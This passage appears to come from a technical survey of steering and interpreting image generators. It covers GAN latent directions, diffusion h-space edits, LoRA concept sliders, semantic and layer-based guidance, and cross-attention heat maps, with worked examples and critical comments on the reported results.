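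On faces with clear-cut scores, the five boundaries were between 95.6% and 100% accurate. On 480,000 random faces, accuracy was lower, from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose, probably because many of those faces are borderline cases. The evidence that the edits work consists of sample pictures, with no success rate to compare with a bottleneck's steerability. The pictures include many faces with glasses and many in profile, although the training set contained few of either. Shen and colleagues also labelled 4,000 badly generated images and found a direction that repaired some of the flaws.

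When an edit moved a vector more than about five units from the boundary, the result no longer looked like the same person. Fewer than one in a million random vectors in this 512-dimensional space lie that far from a given boundary, so the generator has had practically no training on such inputs.

In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) found directions without using labels. They used StyleGAN, a GAN that converts z into a second vector w and feeds w to every layer. They computed the principal components of a large sample of w vectors. The first component is the direction along which the sample varies most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. A person then moves a slider for each component, watches how the picture changes and names the component.

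Only about the first 20 components made large changes to layout and viewpoint. In one test on cats, Härkönen and colleagues held the first eight fixed and randomised the other 504, which kept the pose roughly constant while the cat's appearance changed. Using eight random directions instead did not separate pose from appearance. A single component can still affect more than one concept. The second component for faces turned the head and also altered the apparent gender, but when the researchers applied it only to the first three layers, it mostly turned the head. Judged again by eye, their directions tended to mix attributes slightly more than directions derived from labelled data.

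In their 2020 work on StyleSpace, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman looked for still smaller units of control, in single channels. StyleGAN converts w into a long list of scaling factors, one for each channel of each layer. Adjusting the factor for some channels changes one local attribute, such as lipstick, and the vector for such an edit has only one nonzero entry.

### Correlated attributes

Directions for different attributes often overlap. The cosine between two directions is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. In Shen and colleagues' GAN, the cosine was 0.49 between age and gender, 0.38 between age and eyeglasses, and 0.52 between gender and eyeglasses. Making a face older therefore tended to make it more masculine.

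The remedy is to subtract the overlap. Suppose the space has two dimensions, the direction for eyeglasses is n₂ = (0, 1) and the direction for age is n₁ = (0.8, 0.6), so that their cosine is 0.6. Moving a face two units along n₁ adds (1.6, 1.2), which takes it 1.2 units towards glasses. Subtracting the projection of n₁ onto n₂ gives a new direction:

n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂) · n₂ = (0.8, 0.6) − 0.6 · (0, 1) = (0.8, 0)

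Adding twice this vector, (1.6, 0), doesn't change the glasses score, but it raises the age score by only 1.28 instead of 2 because the removed component contributed the rest. Raising the age score by the full 2 requires a move of 2.5 units, which brings the face closer to the region where edits destroy its identity.

In the sample images, moving along the projected directions added glasses without changing age or gender. The method protects only the attributes that someone has specified, because each needs its own boundary.

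The overlap probably comes from the training photographs, in which older men wear glasses more often than other people do. The coordinates of z are independent, so if age depended on one direction and glasses on another at right angles to it, the two attributes would be unrelated in the generated faces. To reproduce the pattern in the photographs, the generator has to make both attributes depend partly on the same direction. If the scores are exactly linear in z, the correlation between two attributes in the generated faces equals the cosine between their directions. Shen and colleagues measured correlations of 0.42, 0.35 and 0.47 for the three pairs above, close to the cosines. They did not count how often the attributes coincide in the training photographs, so the link to the training data is a likely inference.

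Projection fails when two attributes remain linked even though their directions are nearly at right angles. Shen and colleagues found such a case in StyleGAN's w space, which does not have to follow any fixed distribution. Their age direction also added glasses, although it was nearly at right angles to the glasses direction. The projection was therefore close to zero, and subtracting it changed almost nothing. The orthogonality loss in concept bottlenecks has the same weakness.

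Härkönen and colleagues saw similar side effects in pictures of cars and dogs. Making a car sportier put it on an open road, while making it more of a family car put it in woods or city streets, as car advertisements might. Turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. Making two directions perpendicular does not enable a generator to draw a combination of attributes it has not learned. Härkönen and colleagues found that the direction for wrinkles aged adults but had no significant effect on children, and the one for make-up did little to male faces. Similarly, the bottleneck that Oueslati and colleagues trained almost never added a beard to a woman.

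### The middle of the U-Net

A diffusion model has no such obvious place to edit, because the same network runs dozens of times on a gradually changing image. In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) chose the activation in the middle of the U-Net and called its space h-space. They used pretrained generators of faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits, none of which took a text prompt. Ismail and colleagues later put their concept bottleneck at much the same point in the network.

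Kwon and colleagues found that shifting the predicted noise at every step left the final image almost unchanged. Their explanation depends on how the sampler uses that prediction. With the fresh noise left out, one step of the fast sampler by Song and colleagues is

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · P + D

P = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

D = √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε̂

P is the current estimate of the finished picture, and D adds back the noise that should remain after the step. The predicted noise ε̂ enters P with a minus sign and D with a plus sign, so a shift in it nearly cancels. If ᾱₜ is 0.50 and ᾱₜ₋₁ is 0.51, adding δ to the prediction changes the P term by −0.714 δ and the D term by +0.700 δ, for a net change of −0.014 δ. Kwon and colleagues therefore use the edited prediction in P and the original one in D, which makes the net change −0.714 δ, about fifty times as large. They call this the asymmetric reverse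 process, or Asyrp. Newer editing methods such as *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still build on it.

The cancellation can't hold in general, because guidance also shifts the predicted noise, normally in both terms, and still changes the image. The algebra covers only a single step. Small changes in the same direction at every step can add up, and each one alters the network's next prediction. The asymmetric step is better understood as a way to make an edit much stronger.

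To find a direction, Kwon and colleagues wrote two descriptions, such as "face" and "smiling face", and took the difference between their CLIP vectors. They then trained the edit so that the difference between the CLIP vectors of the edited and original pictures pointed the same way. A second loss penalised changes to the picture. Training used 1,000 images and took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards.

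This produces a small network that computes a slightly different shift for each image and step. For attributes found in the training data, replacing the network's output with an average over 20 images gave nearly identical results, and so did using a single vector averaged over both the images and the editing steps. Scaling the shift up or down changed the attribute gradually, and multiplying it by a negative number reversed the attribute, although training had never used negative multiples. Adding the shifts for two attributes produced both. These findings are based on example pictures.

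The method edits only the early steps, which determine the main content. The model then denoises normally, and the sampler adds some fresh noise near the end to improve quality. The method also works on photographs, because the sampler can run backwards from a photograph to a noise image that reproduces it almost perfectly. Shen and colleagues had much more trouble with this step. Their GAN tended to turn East Asian faces into Western ones before any editing began.

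Eighty people compared Asyrp's edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each attribute. Asyrp received 94.9% of the overall preferences for ordinary facial attributes, 76.8% for churches, and 63.1% for changes outside the training data, such as turning a person into a Pixar character. These percentages measure preference over one competitor, not how often an edit succeeds. Kwon and colleagues also report that their edits seldom changed the overall style or the objects around the main subject.

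*Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) extends the study of h-space to the styles of individual artists, using a latent diffusion model, the type that includes Stable Diffusion. Activations from different artists formed separate clusters at all four noise levels tested. This shows that style can be identified from these activations, but not that the model uses this information.

*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) shows that adding a difference vector in h-space at every step can produce a smile, but notes that h-space activations do not completely determine the image. The U-Net's skip connections and the starting noise supply the remaining information, much as they do around a concept bottleneck.

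### Other ways to find the vector

The GAN method also works for diffusion models when labelled images are available. As *ColorwAI* (2024) describes it, Boundary Diffusion finds a boundary between two groups in the diffusion model's internal space and moves perpendicular to that boundary, without adding any parameters to the model.

Labels are easier to obtain for text-to-image models because the prompt can supply them. A common method is to run the model on prompts with a concept and on matching prompts without it, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction. Prakash and colleagues did this with as few as two prompts, "a photo of a Black man" and "a photo of a man", on a fine-tuned copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then trained a small network to translate activations from that copy into those of the original model, and used it to transfer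 the direction. In their examples, the transferred direction changed images of a man and a child as intended, so the transfer is possible, but there are too few examples to judge how reliable it is.

In *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions*, Li and colleagues generated pictures from a prompt that names a concept, such as "a female person", and then removed the concept from the prompt. They kept the model frozen and trained one vector in h-space to reduce the error in predicting the noise added to those pictures. The shortened prompt no longer specifies "female", so the vector has to supply it. The resulting vectors also worked with other prompts, and they used them to balance gender in pictures of professions and to suppress unsafe content. The related slider methods train a small set of added weights instead of a vector.

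Other methods use no labels or descriptions. In 2023, Park and colleagues looked for the changes to the noisy image that produce the largest change in h-space. They computed these from the network's derivatives and obtained directions that altered attributes such as age. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) also searches without labels and applies the directions it finds through the asymmetric step. A person still has to look at the results and name the directions, as with GANSpace and with sparse autoencoders, which learn thousands of directions at once.

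### Testing the straight line

A direction can lead from one state to another without passing through the states in between. Wavy hair is between straight and curly hair, and a chrysalis comes between a caterpillar and a butterfly but is not a mixture of the two. Butt, Skierś and colleagues tested whether the activations for such intermediate states lie on the line between the activations for the end states in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

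They used two versions of FLUX.1. The main results cover ten concepts: hair curliness, hair length, beard length, facial expression, human age, dog age, moon phase, weather, season and butterfly metamorphosis. For each concept, they wrote five prompts in order, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, and kept the rest of the prompt and the starting noise the same. They recorded what block 18 of the network added to each image patch, after finding that removing this contribution made the attribute disappear from the picture.

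Butt and colleagues then averaged the activations for the first and last states over 700 starting noises and drew a line between the two averages. Using other noises, they measured how far the intermediate states departed from this line, on a scale from 0 for a state on the line to 1 for a displacement at right angles to it. For every concept, all the intermediate states scored above 0.4, and most scored above 0.7.

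The size of this deviation depends on how the measure is defined, and the paper gives no formula. Butt and colleagues conclude that at most 30% of the displacement typically lies along the line, which follows if the measure is a share of squared length. However, they call it a residual norm. If it compares plain lengths, a score of 0.7 means that the component along the line is √(1 − 0.7²), or 71%, of the displacement's length. The states are clearly off the line in both cases, but in the second a straight direction accounts for much more of the displacement.

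Some of the sequences would be hard to place on any line. Autumn, for example, does not look like a midpoint between spring and deep winter. Each word in a prompt may also bring its own associations, so "coily" could change more than the curl of the hair. Hair length and beard length are more telling because they seem to be simple matters of degree, yet their intermediate states also fell off the line between the endpoints.

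The alternative that Butt and colleagues propose, KANSteer, replaces the line with a learned curve. One function e converts an activation x into a single number, its position along the concept. Another function γ converts a position back into a point in activation space. The edit is

x′ = x + γ(e(x) + m) − γ(e(x))

For a straight γ, the difference is the same everywhere, which gives ordinary steering. With a curved γ, it depends on how far along the concept the image already is, so the method steers straight hair and wavy hair differently. Training fits the differences between all pairs of the five states and penalises positions that come out in the wrong order. The researchers trained the curve on one-step images from FLUX.1-schnell, the fast version of FLUX.1, and used it unchanged in the other settings.

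The table gives averages over the concepts, with the straight line first and the curve second. Directional CLIP measures whether the picture changed in the direction the text describes. FID compares the steered pictures with pictures made by prompting for each state directly. The last column gives the share of the real change in activation that each method failed to reproduce.

| Setting | Directional CLIP (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | Unexplained change |
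|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, 1 step | 0.108 / 0.170 | 47.9 / 28.6 | 62% / 47% |
| FLUX.1-schnell, 4 steps | 0.086 / 0.149 | 38.2 / 28.3 | 49% / 45% |
| FLUX.1-dev, 50 steps | 0.053 / 0.110 | 46.7 / 33.8 | 54% / 48% |

In the images, the linear direction tended to keep hair straight for most of the range and then make it suddenly curly, while the curve passed through wavy hair. When the researchers trained both methods on only the first three states and steered to all five, the curve again did better, with an FID of 61.7 against 89.1 for the linear direction. Both figures are far worse than those for states within the trained range.

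Some concepts depart from these averages. With one step, the line scored higher than the curve on directional CLIP for turning a spring tree into an autumn one (0.155 against 0.098). The curve also altered the picture more for several concepts. When it lengthened shaved hair to very long, the perceptual distance from the original was 0.289, against 0.134 for the line. But the line had made little of the intended change there, with a directional CLIP score of 0.029 against the curve's 0.219.

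The curve reproduces only a little over half of the real change in activation. It is also not strongly bent. Even for hair curliness, the most curved concept reported, a straight line captures 75% of the variation along the learned curve.

Linear steering is still usable for small changes, and often for moving between two endpoints. Butt and colleagues describe linearity as a local approximation, and note that for human age the straight direction still reached the target. But their results are evidence against treating m as an even scale of how much of a concept a picture contains. Halfway along the vector from straight to coily hair, for example, the picture may still show straight hair. This doesn't contradict Kwon and colleagues, who could strengthen smiles gradually, because they used a different network and a shorter range.

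## Sliders and guidance for single attributes

Steering along a direction changes a model's activations while it generates a picture. A slider instead changes the model's weights by adding new ones, scaled by an amount the user chooses, so raising one number might make every generated person older. The added weights form an adapter, which users can combine with other adapters or remove. Guidance can also control a single attribute, and it needs no new weights because it combines several of the model's predictions at each step.

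### The low-rank adapter

Most of a network's weights are in matrices. A layer with the matrix W₀ turns its input x into W₀·x. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze this matrix and trained an addition to it, made from two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + α · B·A

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. The scale α is the slider. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and a negative α reverses the adapter's effect on the layer.

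Retraining W₀ would adjust d·k numbers, while the adapter has only (d + k)·r, as Li, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Concept Mining in Text-to-image Diffusion Models*. For a layer with 1,280 inputs and 1,280 outputs, that is 10,240 numbers at rank 4 instead of 1,638,400, or 160 times fewer. *CASL* (2026) gives rank 4 as the setting for its sliders on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Hu and colleagues developed the method for language models. For GPT-3, it reduced the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

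At rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so the adapter adds α · (a·x) · b to the layer's output. If x = (1, 2), a = (0.5, 0.5) and b = (0.2, −0.1), then a·x is 1.5, and at α = 1 the adapter adds (0.3, −0.15). This doubles at α = 2 and changes sign at α = −1. The effect resembles steering along the direction b, except that the size of the shift depends on the input. A slider usually makes such additions in many layers and at many steps, so doubling α doesn't simply double the change in the picture.

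### Training a slider from opposed prompts

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, trained adapters of this kind for single attributes. For age, the neutral prompt c could be "person", with "old person" as c₊ and "young person" as c₋. The frozen model predicts the noise for all three, and training uses the combination as its target:

ε_target = ε(xₜ, c) + η · [ε(xₜ, c₊) − ε(xₜ, c₋)]

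Training minimises the squared difference between this prediction and the one the model makes with the adapter when given only the neutral prompt. In effect, the adapter stores a form of guidance in its weights, so generation no longer needs the opposed prompts or the extra predictions.

The target follows from a statement about probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues wanted a model that generates a picture X with a probability proportional to

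P(X | c) · [P(c₊ | X) / P(c₋ | X)]^η

This favours pictures that look old over ones that look young. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets equals P(X | c₊) / P(X | c₋) times a constant. Taking the logarithm turns the products into sums. A diffusion model's noise prediction approximates the gradient of such a log probability, up to a scaling factor.

A single pair of prompts can carry unwanted associations. If the model draws old people with a different mix of races or genders than young people, the slider will learn that difference too. The remedy is to add further words p, such as the names of races, to both sides:

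ε_target = ε(xₜ, c) + η · Σₚ [ε(xₜ, c₊ with p) − ε(xₜ, c₋ with p)]

Each bracket now compares old and young people of the same race, which should cancel much of the effect of race. As with projection in GANs, this protects only the attributes that someone has listed.

### Effects on the attribute and on the rest of the picture

The main tests used SDXL, with 2,500 images per attribute. The table compares the sliders with Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits a picture through the model's cross-attention layers, and with a baseline that adds guidance from a second prompt partway through generation. Each cell lists the gain in CLIP score for the requested attribute, then LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to measure the distance between the original and edited pictures. A lower LPIPS means less change.

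| Attribute | Concept Sliders | Prompt-to-Prompt | Added prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.93 / 0.06 | 1.10 / 0.15 | 3.14 / 0.13 |
| Hair | 5.59 / 0.10 | 3.45 / 0.15 | 5.14 / 0.15 |
| Sky | 1.56 / 0.13 | 0.43 / 0.15 | 1.55 / 0.14 |
| Rusty | 7.60 / 0.09 | 7.67 / 0.25 | 6.67 / 0.18 |

The sliders changed the pictures least in every row, as measured by LPIPS. They also raised the CLIP score most on three of the four attributes, although Gandikota and colleagues describe their scores as consistently higher. Weak edits would also lower LPIPS, but the sliders' edits were mostly stronger than the alternatives.

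For age, the researchers also measured how often an edit changed a person's race or gender. The figure was 0.10 for the slider, 0.33 for Prompt-to-Prompt and 0.38 for the added prompt. They label it a percentage, but it is presumably a share, which would mean one picture in ten for the slider. Without the extra prompts that hold race fixed, the slider's figure rose to 0.36. When they kept those prompts but trained without the low-rank restriction, it was 0.19, and LPIPS rose from 0.06 to 0.23, so the restriction limits unintended changes as well as saving space. They don't explain how they detected changes of race or gender.

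Some of the stability comes from timing. The original model runs alone for the first steps, which fix much of the layout, and the adapter is switched on afterwards. Switching it on later preserves more of the structure but weakens the edit. On average, the best compromise was to switch it on between timesteps 850 and 750, counting down from 1,000.

These figures are average changes, not steerability scores. They don't show how many people without grey hair or wrinkles acquired them, so they can't be ranked against the bottleneck results. The slider changed attributes with clear opposites, such as cheap and expensive, about equally in both directions, but it had much less effect in the negative direction on concepts that are hard to negate, such as wearing no glasses.

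The most practical test was a slider for fixing hands, which SDXL often distorted. Its positive prompt described realistic hands with five fingers, and its negative prompt described badly drawn hands. Human raters found distorted hands in 62% of 150 pictures made without the slider and 22% of 150 made with it. A more general repair slider was preferred for realism in about 80% of comparisons. FID improved when the researchers pushed the slider towards more distortion, so it was a poor guide to success here.

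### Sliders from pairs of images

Some attributes are hard to put into words, such as the exact shape of an eyebrow. For these, Gandikota and colleagues used pairs of images that differ in the attribute. If x^A has small eyes and x^B has large ones, training minimises

‖ε₋(xₜ^A) − ε‖² + ‖ε₊(xₜ^B) − ε‖²

Here ε₋ and ε₊ are the model's noise predictions with the adapter at a negative and a positive scale, and ε is the real noise. The adapter learns little from what the two images share, because a change that lowers the prediction error at one sign tends to raise it at the other.

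The eye-size slider enlarged the average eye area to 2.75 times the original, close to the change in the training pairs, with an LPIPS of 0.06. Two methods that teach a model a new concept from example images, Custom Diffusion and Textual Inversion, enlarged the eyes less and had LPIPS values above 0.2. Their pictures often included blonde hair or blue eyes, which the training examples happened to share.

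The researchers also made image pairs with StyleGAN by adjusting single channels, one of which controls the distance between the eyes. In the published examples, sliders trained on these pairs reproduced the effects in a diffusion model.

Later work has extended the technique. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) describes an adapter that turns a scene's lights on or off in a flow-matching model. The method runs the model with the adapter's weight at +s and at −s to obtain a signed direction in the predicted velocity. The sign of the weight then selects light or dark. *FreeSliders* (2025) presents training-free sliders for images, audio and video.

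### Finding sliders without naming them first

A Concept Slider requires someone to choose the attribute. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, start from a prompt such as "picture of a monster" and look for the main ways in which the model's pictures of monsters differ:

1. The model generates about 5,000 pictures from the prompt, each from different noise. CLIP converts the model's estimates of the finished pictures, taken throughout generation, into vectors.
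2. Principal component analysis, which GANSpace used on GANs, gives perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on.
3. For each direction, training fits a rank-one adapter. The loss is 1 − cos(Δφᵢ, vᵢ), where Δφᵢ is the change in the CLIP vector when adapter i is on.

Each slider is named after training, according to its effect on pictures, whereas the concepts in a concept bottleneck are named before training begins. To name the sliders, the researchers showed the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet pairs of pictures, with and without each slider, and asked it what had changed. They note that its answers were not always accurate. For example, it named one slider for the prompt "scientist" as a lab technician, though the pictures could equally show a scientist.

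The directions also depend on the network that compares the pictures. Analysing the diffusion model's own output instead of CLIP vectors produced sliders for colour, texture and shape, while using FaceNet, a face-recognition network, produced sliders for details of faces. SliderSpace therefore finds the variations that a chosen second network is good at distinguishing, rather than a unique set of concepts inside the generator. Training only pulls each slider towards its own component, so the method doesn't guarantee that the finished sliders are perpendicular, although the paper claims it does.

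Most experiments used SDXL-DMD, a fast four-step version of SDXL whose pictures for a given prompt tend to look alike. Finding 64 sliders took under two hours on one graphics card. In 72.4% of comparisons, people judged grids of pictures made with randomly chosen sliders to be more diverse than grids of ordinary SDXL-DMD output. For artistic styles, ten discovered directions covered the range of a hand-compiled artist collection about as well as 64 Concept Sliders, as measured by FID. With 64 general-purpose sliders, the FID on everyday captions improved from 15.52 to 12.12, close to the 11.72 of full SDXL. These results concern variety and don't show how often a slider changes only the attribute in its caption.

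### A narrow module without named concepts

Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, describe their control module as "bottlenecked", which might suggest a concept bottleneck. The module averages the prompt's token vectors, and a small network turns the result into a code v, typically of 16 numbers. Other small layers use this code to adjust the activation h in the middle and later blocks of the U-Net:

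Δ = s · f(t) · [γ(v) ⊙ GN(h) + β(v)]

GN(h) is the normalised activation, γ(v) and β(v) are learned lists of multipliers and offsets, and ⊙ is element-wise multiplication. The factor f(t) keeps the adjustment small in the early steps. The user sets only the overall strength s.

None of the 16 numbers stands for a named concept. Wu and Summa trained the module on about 250 pictures in one artistic style, using the standard noise-prediction loss, with no labels and no loss term to tie a number to an attribute. The prompt determines the code, and the only named control is s, which sets the strength of the style, such as Art Nouveau. The module is a bottleneck only in the sense that it is narrow, since generation doesn't have to pass through it. At s = 0, the original model runs exactly as before.

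The module does make a smooth slider for style. In all four styles tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5, raising s always brought the pictures closer to the style and further from the original. With an ordinary low-rank adapter of similar size, trained on the same Art Nouveau pictures, the shift towards the style reversed at high scales. At three settings where the two preserved content to a similar degree, the module's shift towards the style was 33%, 41% and 80% larger than the adapter's. The 80% comparison is the least even, because the module also changed the pictures somewhat more. The adapter wasn't trained on opposed prompts or image pairs, as Concept Sliders are, so the result doesn't directly apply to them. All the measurements used automatic scores rather than human judges.

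### What a slider reveals about the model

A working slider shows that a small change to the weights can change an attribute. Gandikota and colleagues conclude from the hand slider that SDXL already had a latent ability to draw better hands. This inference is reasonable for sliders trained on prompts, since every training target came from the frozen model's predictions. It is less convincing for sliders trained on images, which can add outside information. For example, the eye-distance slider shows that a diffusion model can learn an effect from StyleGAN, but this doesn't establish that the model already had a variable for eye distance.

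The adapter's weights don't explain the attribute either. For any invertible r by r matrix M, the matrices B·M and M⁻¹·A have the same product as B and A, so a single entry in B or A has no fixed meaning. The adapter's changes are also spread over many layers. One adapter might make faces older by strengthening whatever the model already uses to represent age, and another by adding wrinkles and grey hair separately, yet their pictures could look much the same.

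A slider also can't measure a concept in an image. With an age slider, for example, the scale α is how strongly the user applied the adapter, which doesn't tell us how old the person in the picture looks. A concept bottleneck at least predicts whether its concept is present.

### Guidance towards a second description

*SEGA* (2023) introduces Semantic Guidance, which controls an attribute without training anything. The user adds a short description e, such as "glasses", to the main prompt, and the sampler adds a term γ to the usual guided prediction:

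ε̂ = ε_guided + γ

To obtain γ, the sampler computes the difference ψ = ε(xₜ, e) − ε(xₜ, no prompt), or its negative to remove the concept. It keeps the values of ψ that are largest in magnitude, multiplies them by an edit strength, and sets the rest to zero. If ψ were (0.1, −0.9, 0.2, 0.05, −0.1) and the sampler kept the largest fifth, an edit strength of 5 would give γ = (0, −4.5, 0, 0, 0).

Keeping between 1% and 5% of the values was enough. For a 512 by 512 image in Stable Diffusion 1.5, that is roughly 160 to 820 of 16,384 numbers. *SEGA* interprets this sparsity as a sign that concepts are largely isolated from one another, which would allow several edits at once. But each number belongs to a position in the image grid, not to a unit inside the network. The largest differences for "glasses" are probably around the eyes, so some of the isolation may only reflect where things are in the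 image.

The method also has a warm-up period, which delays the edit until the layout has formed, and a momentum term, which strengthens changes that keep the same direction from step to step. To combine several edits, the sampler adds their γ terms. For example, subtracting "male" from a portrait of a king and adding "female" gives a queen. When the researchers computed the term for glasses on one picture and added it while generating others, all the faces wore glasses. These results conflict with Kwon and colleagues' view that the predicted noise is unsuited to such edits. The method also works with Paella and DeepFloyd-IF, whose designs differ from Stable Diffusion's.

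### Guidance through selected layers

In *Concept Guidance*, Röhrich, Hans and colleagues (2026) look for the network layers that matter to a concept and strengthen those layers' influence. They tested the method on three targets: legible text, well-formed hands and general attractiveness. Each target needs an automatic scorer, such as a text-recognition program for legible text.

For each layer, they skip it to obtain a worse noise prediction, guide the picture away from that prediction, and score the results. If pᵢ is the average score for layer i and p₀ is the score under ordinary guidance, the layer's weight is ωᵢ = pᵢ − p₀. At each step of later generations, the method combines the predictions made without the best few layers:

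ε_neg = Σ ωᵢ · ε(without layer i) / Σ ωᵢ

ε̂ = ε_neg + λ · (ε − ε_neg)

Here ε is the usual guided prediction. A λ above 1 extrapolates away from the weakened model, and values of 2 to 2.5 generally worked best. Choosing the layers for one target in Stable Diffusion 3 took 2,400 images and about four hours on one GPU.

The table gives the scores under ordinary guidance, then the scores with several layers skipped. All four models are transformers, but PixArt-α doesn't produce legible text.

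| Model | Text | Hands | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | – | 0.357 / 0.509 | 6.667 / 6.722 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.476 / 0.490 | 0.651 / 0.684 | 6.197 / 6.348 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.580 / 0.610 | 0.646 / 0.679 | 6.276 / 6.368 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.481 / 0.510 | 0.672 / 0.675 | 6.448 / 6.657 |

Röhrich and colleagues report an average gain of 8.1%. Much of it comes from a 42% improvement for hands in PixArt-α, while the other ten results improved by about 3% on average. Skipping several layers didn't always beat skipping one. The researchers used the same kind of scorer to select the layers and evaluate the results, so some of the gain may be specific to that scorer. They also ran a broader check with HPSv3, a model that predicts human preferences. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it scored the new pictures higher in 74.6% of cases for attractiveness, 62.6% for hands and 48.4%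 for text. They present this as human preference, but no people took part. On FLUX.1-dev, skipping even one layer nearly doubled the generation time, from 12.9 to 25.3 seconds.

Results for two targets at once are less consistent than the paper suggests. On FLUX.1-dev, targeting text and hands together improved the text but lowered the hand score from 0.554 to 0.538. The figures for hands and attractiveness on Stable Diffusion 3.5 repeat those for PixArt-α, apparently by mistake.

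The researchers also computed a measure of each layer's link to a concept, which they call mutual information. They skipped the layer, measured how far the prompt moved the noise prediction, and subtracted the same quantity for a prompt without the concept. The measure correlated strongly with the layers' usefulness for guidance, at 0.69 to 0.96, but its meaning is less clear. A high value indicates that the concept still has a strong influence without the layer, which could equally mean that the model doesn't need the layer for the concept.

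A selected layer can affect more than one concept. In FLUX.1-dev, layer 9 is among the best layers for both text and hands, and layer 15 is among the best for both hands and attractiveness. Strengthening layer 15 to improve hands therefore also strengthens its other effects, and skipping the whole layer can't show which of its activations matter for hands.

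## Locating a concept with attention maps and causal tests

Skipping a whole layer, as Concept Guidance does, gives only a rough idea of where a model handles a concept. Cross-attention layers give more detail because they assign each word of the prompt a weight at every position in the image. Researchers can display these weights as a heat map showing where a word has influence. To find out whether the image depends on a particular part of the network, they have to change that part and generate the image again.

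### A heat map for one word

The weights come from the softmax in the cross-attention formula. Suppose a prompt has two words, "apple" and "table", and the image grid has four positions. At the first position, the score is 2 for "apple" and 0 for "table". The softmax gives "apple" a weight of e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88 and "table" the remaining 0.12. If the pairs of scores at the other positions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2), the map for "apple" is (0.88, 0.73, 0.27, 0.12).

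A real model produces many such maps for each word, because each layer computes attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, and repeats this at every denoising step. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) combined the maps from Stable Diffusion 2.0 with a method called DAAM, which enlarges each map to the size of the picture and adds them up over all heads, layers and steps. If the example had a second map of (0.80, 0.35, 0.15, 0.10), the average would be (0.84, 0.54, 0.21, 0.11). To draw an outline, DAAM keeps the positions whose value is at least a chosen fraction of the maximum. With a fraction of 0.4, the cutoff is 0.34, so the first two positions count as apple.

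Tang and colleagues generated 200 pictures, outlined the objects by hand and compared these outlines with DAAM's. They measured the match by intersection over union, the area two outlines share divided by the area they cover together, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the apple in the example actually filled only the first position, the score would be 50. For 80 common types of object, DAAM scored 64.8 on pictures from ordinary captions and 60.8 on pictures from captions with swapped nouns. The best other method not trained on labelled outlines scored 35.8 and 42.9, though DAAM had an advantage because it was given the words to look for. A network trained on such outlines scored 84.0 and 80.0.

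Human raters rated DAAM's maps about "good" for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and closer to "fair" for numerals and adverbs. DAAM treats all attention heads alike, although some respond much more to a given concept than others. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) uses head relevance vectors, which measure how strongly each head responds to a visual concept.

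### Reusing the maps to edit a picture

*Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) starts from the observation that the layout of a picture depends on its cross-attention maps. The method runs the original and the edited prompt side by side. In the edited run, a cross-attention layer would normally compute M*·V*, where M* contains the attention weights and V* the values for the edited prompt. Prompt-to-Prompt replaces the weights with those from the original run:

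output = M · V*

If the prompt changes from "a cat on a sofa" to "a dog on a sofa", the positions that had received information from "cat" now receive it from "dog", and the sofa should stay roughly where it was. A user can also carry over the map of a single word, which in one example preserved a butterfly while its surroundings changed. *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that multiplying a word's attention weights makes its object more or less prominent.

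Prompt-to-Prompt changes the attention maps and observes the result, so it provides evidence that the maps help cause the layout. Tang and colleagues used the same approach to check why their heat maps for descriptive adjectives spread far beyond the objects described. When they fixed the layout and changed only the adjective, the whole picture changed, which was consistent with the maps. They also found that Stable Diffusion often drew only one animal when asked for two similar ones, such as a giraffe and a zebra, and that the heat maps for the two animals overlapped more in pictures with such errors.

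### Maps for words outside the prompt

DAAM can only map words that are in the prompt. In a transformer such as FLUX, adding the word "sky" just to get its map would change the picture, because the vectors for the prompt and the image influence each other in every layer. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adding concept tokens that receive information but don't pass any on.

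The concept tokens go through the layers with the same weights as the prompt's tokens. In each attention layer, they collect information from the image patches and from one another. The patches and the prompt ignore them, so the picture stays the same. To make a map, the method takes the attention layer's output vectors for the patches, oₓ, and for the concepts, o_c, and computes

map = softmax(oₓ · o_cᵀ)

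If a patch has the vector (1, 2), "sky" has (0, 1) and "dragon" has (1, 0), the patch's dot product is 2 with "sky" and 1 with "dragon". The softmax converts these into attention weights of 73% for "sky" and 27% for "dragon". Averaging the weights over the layers gives the final map.

Helbling and colleagues tested the method on photographs with known object outlines, adding noise to the photographs before passing them to FLUX. The table gives intersection over union for photographs with one main object, from ImageNet-Segmentation and PascalVOC, and for PascalVOC photographs with several classes. DINO is an image-recognition network that cannot make separate maps for different words.

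| Method | ImageNet | PascalVOC, one class | PascalVOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
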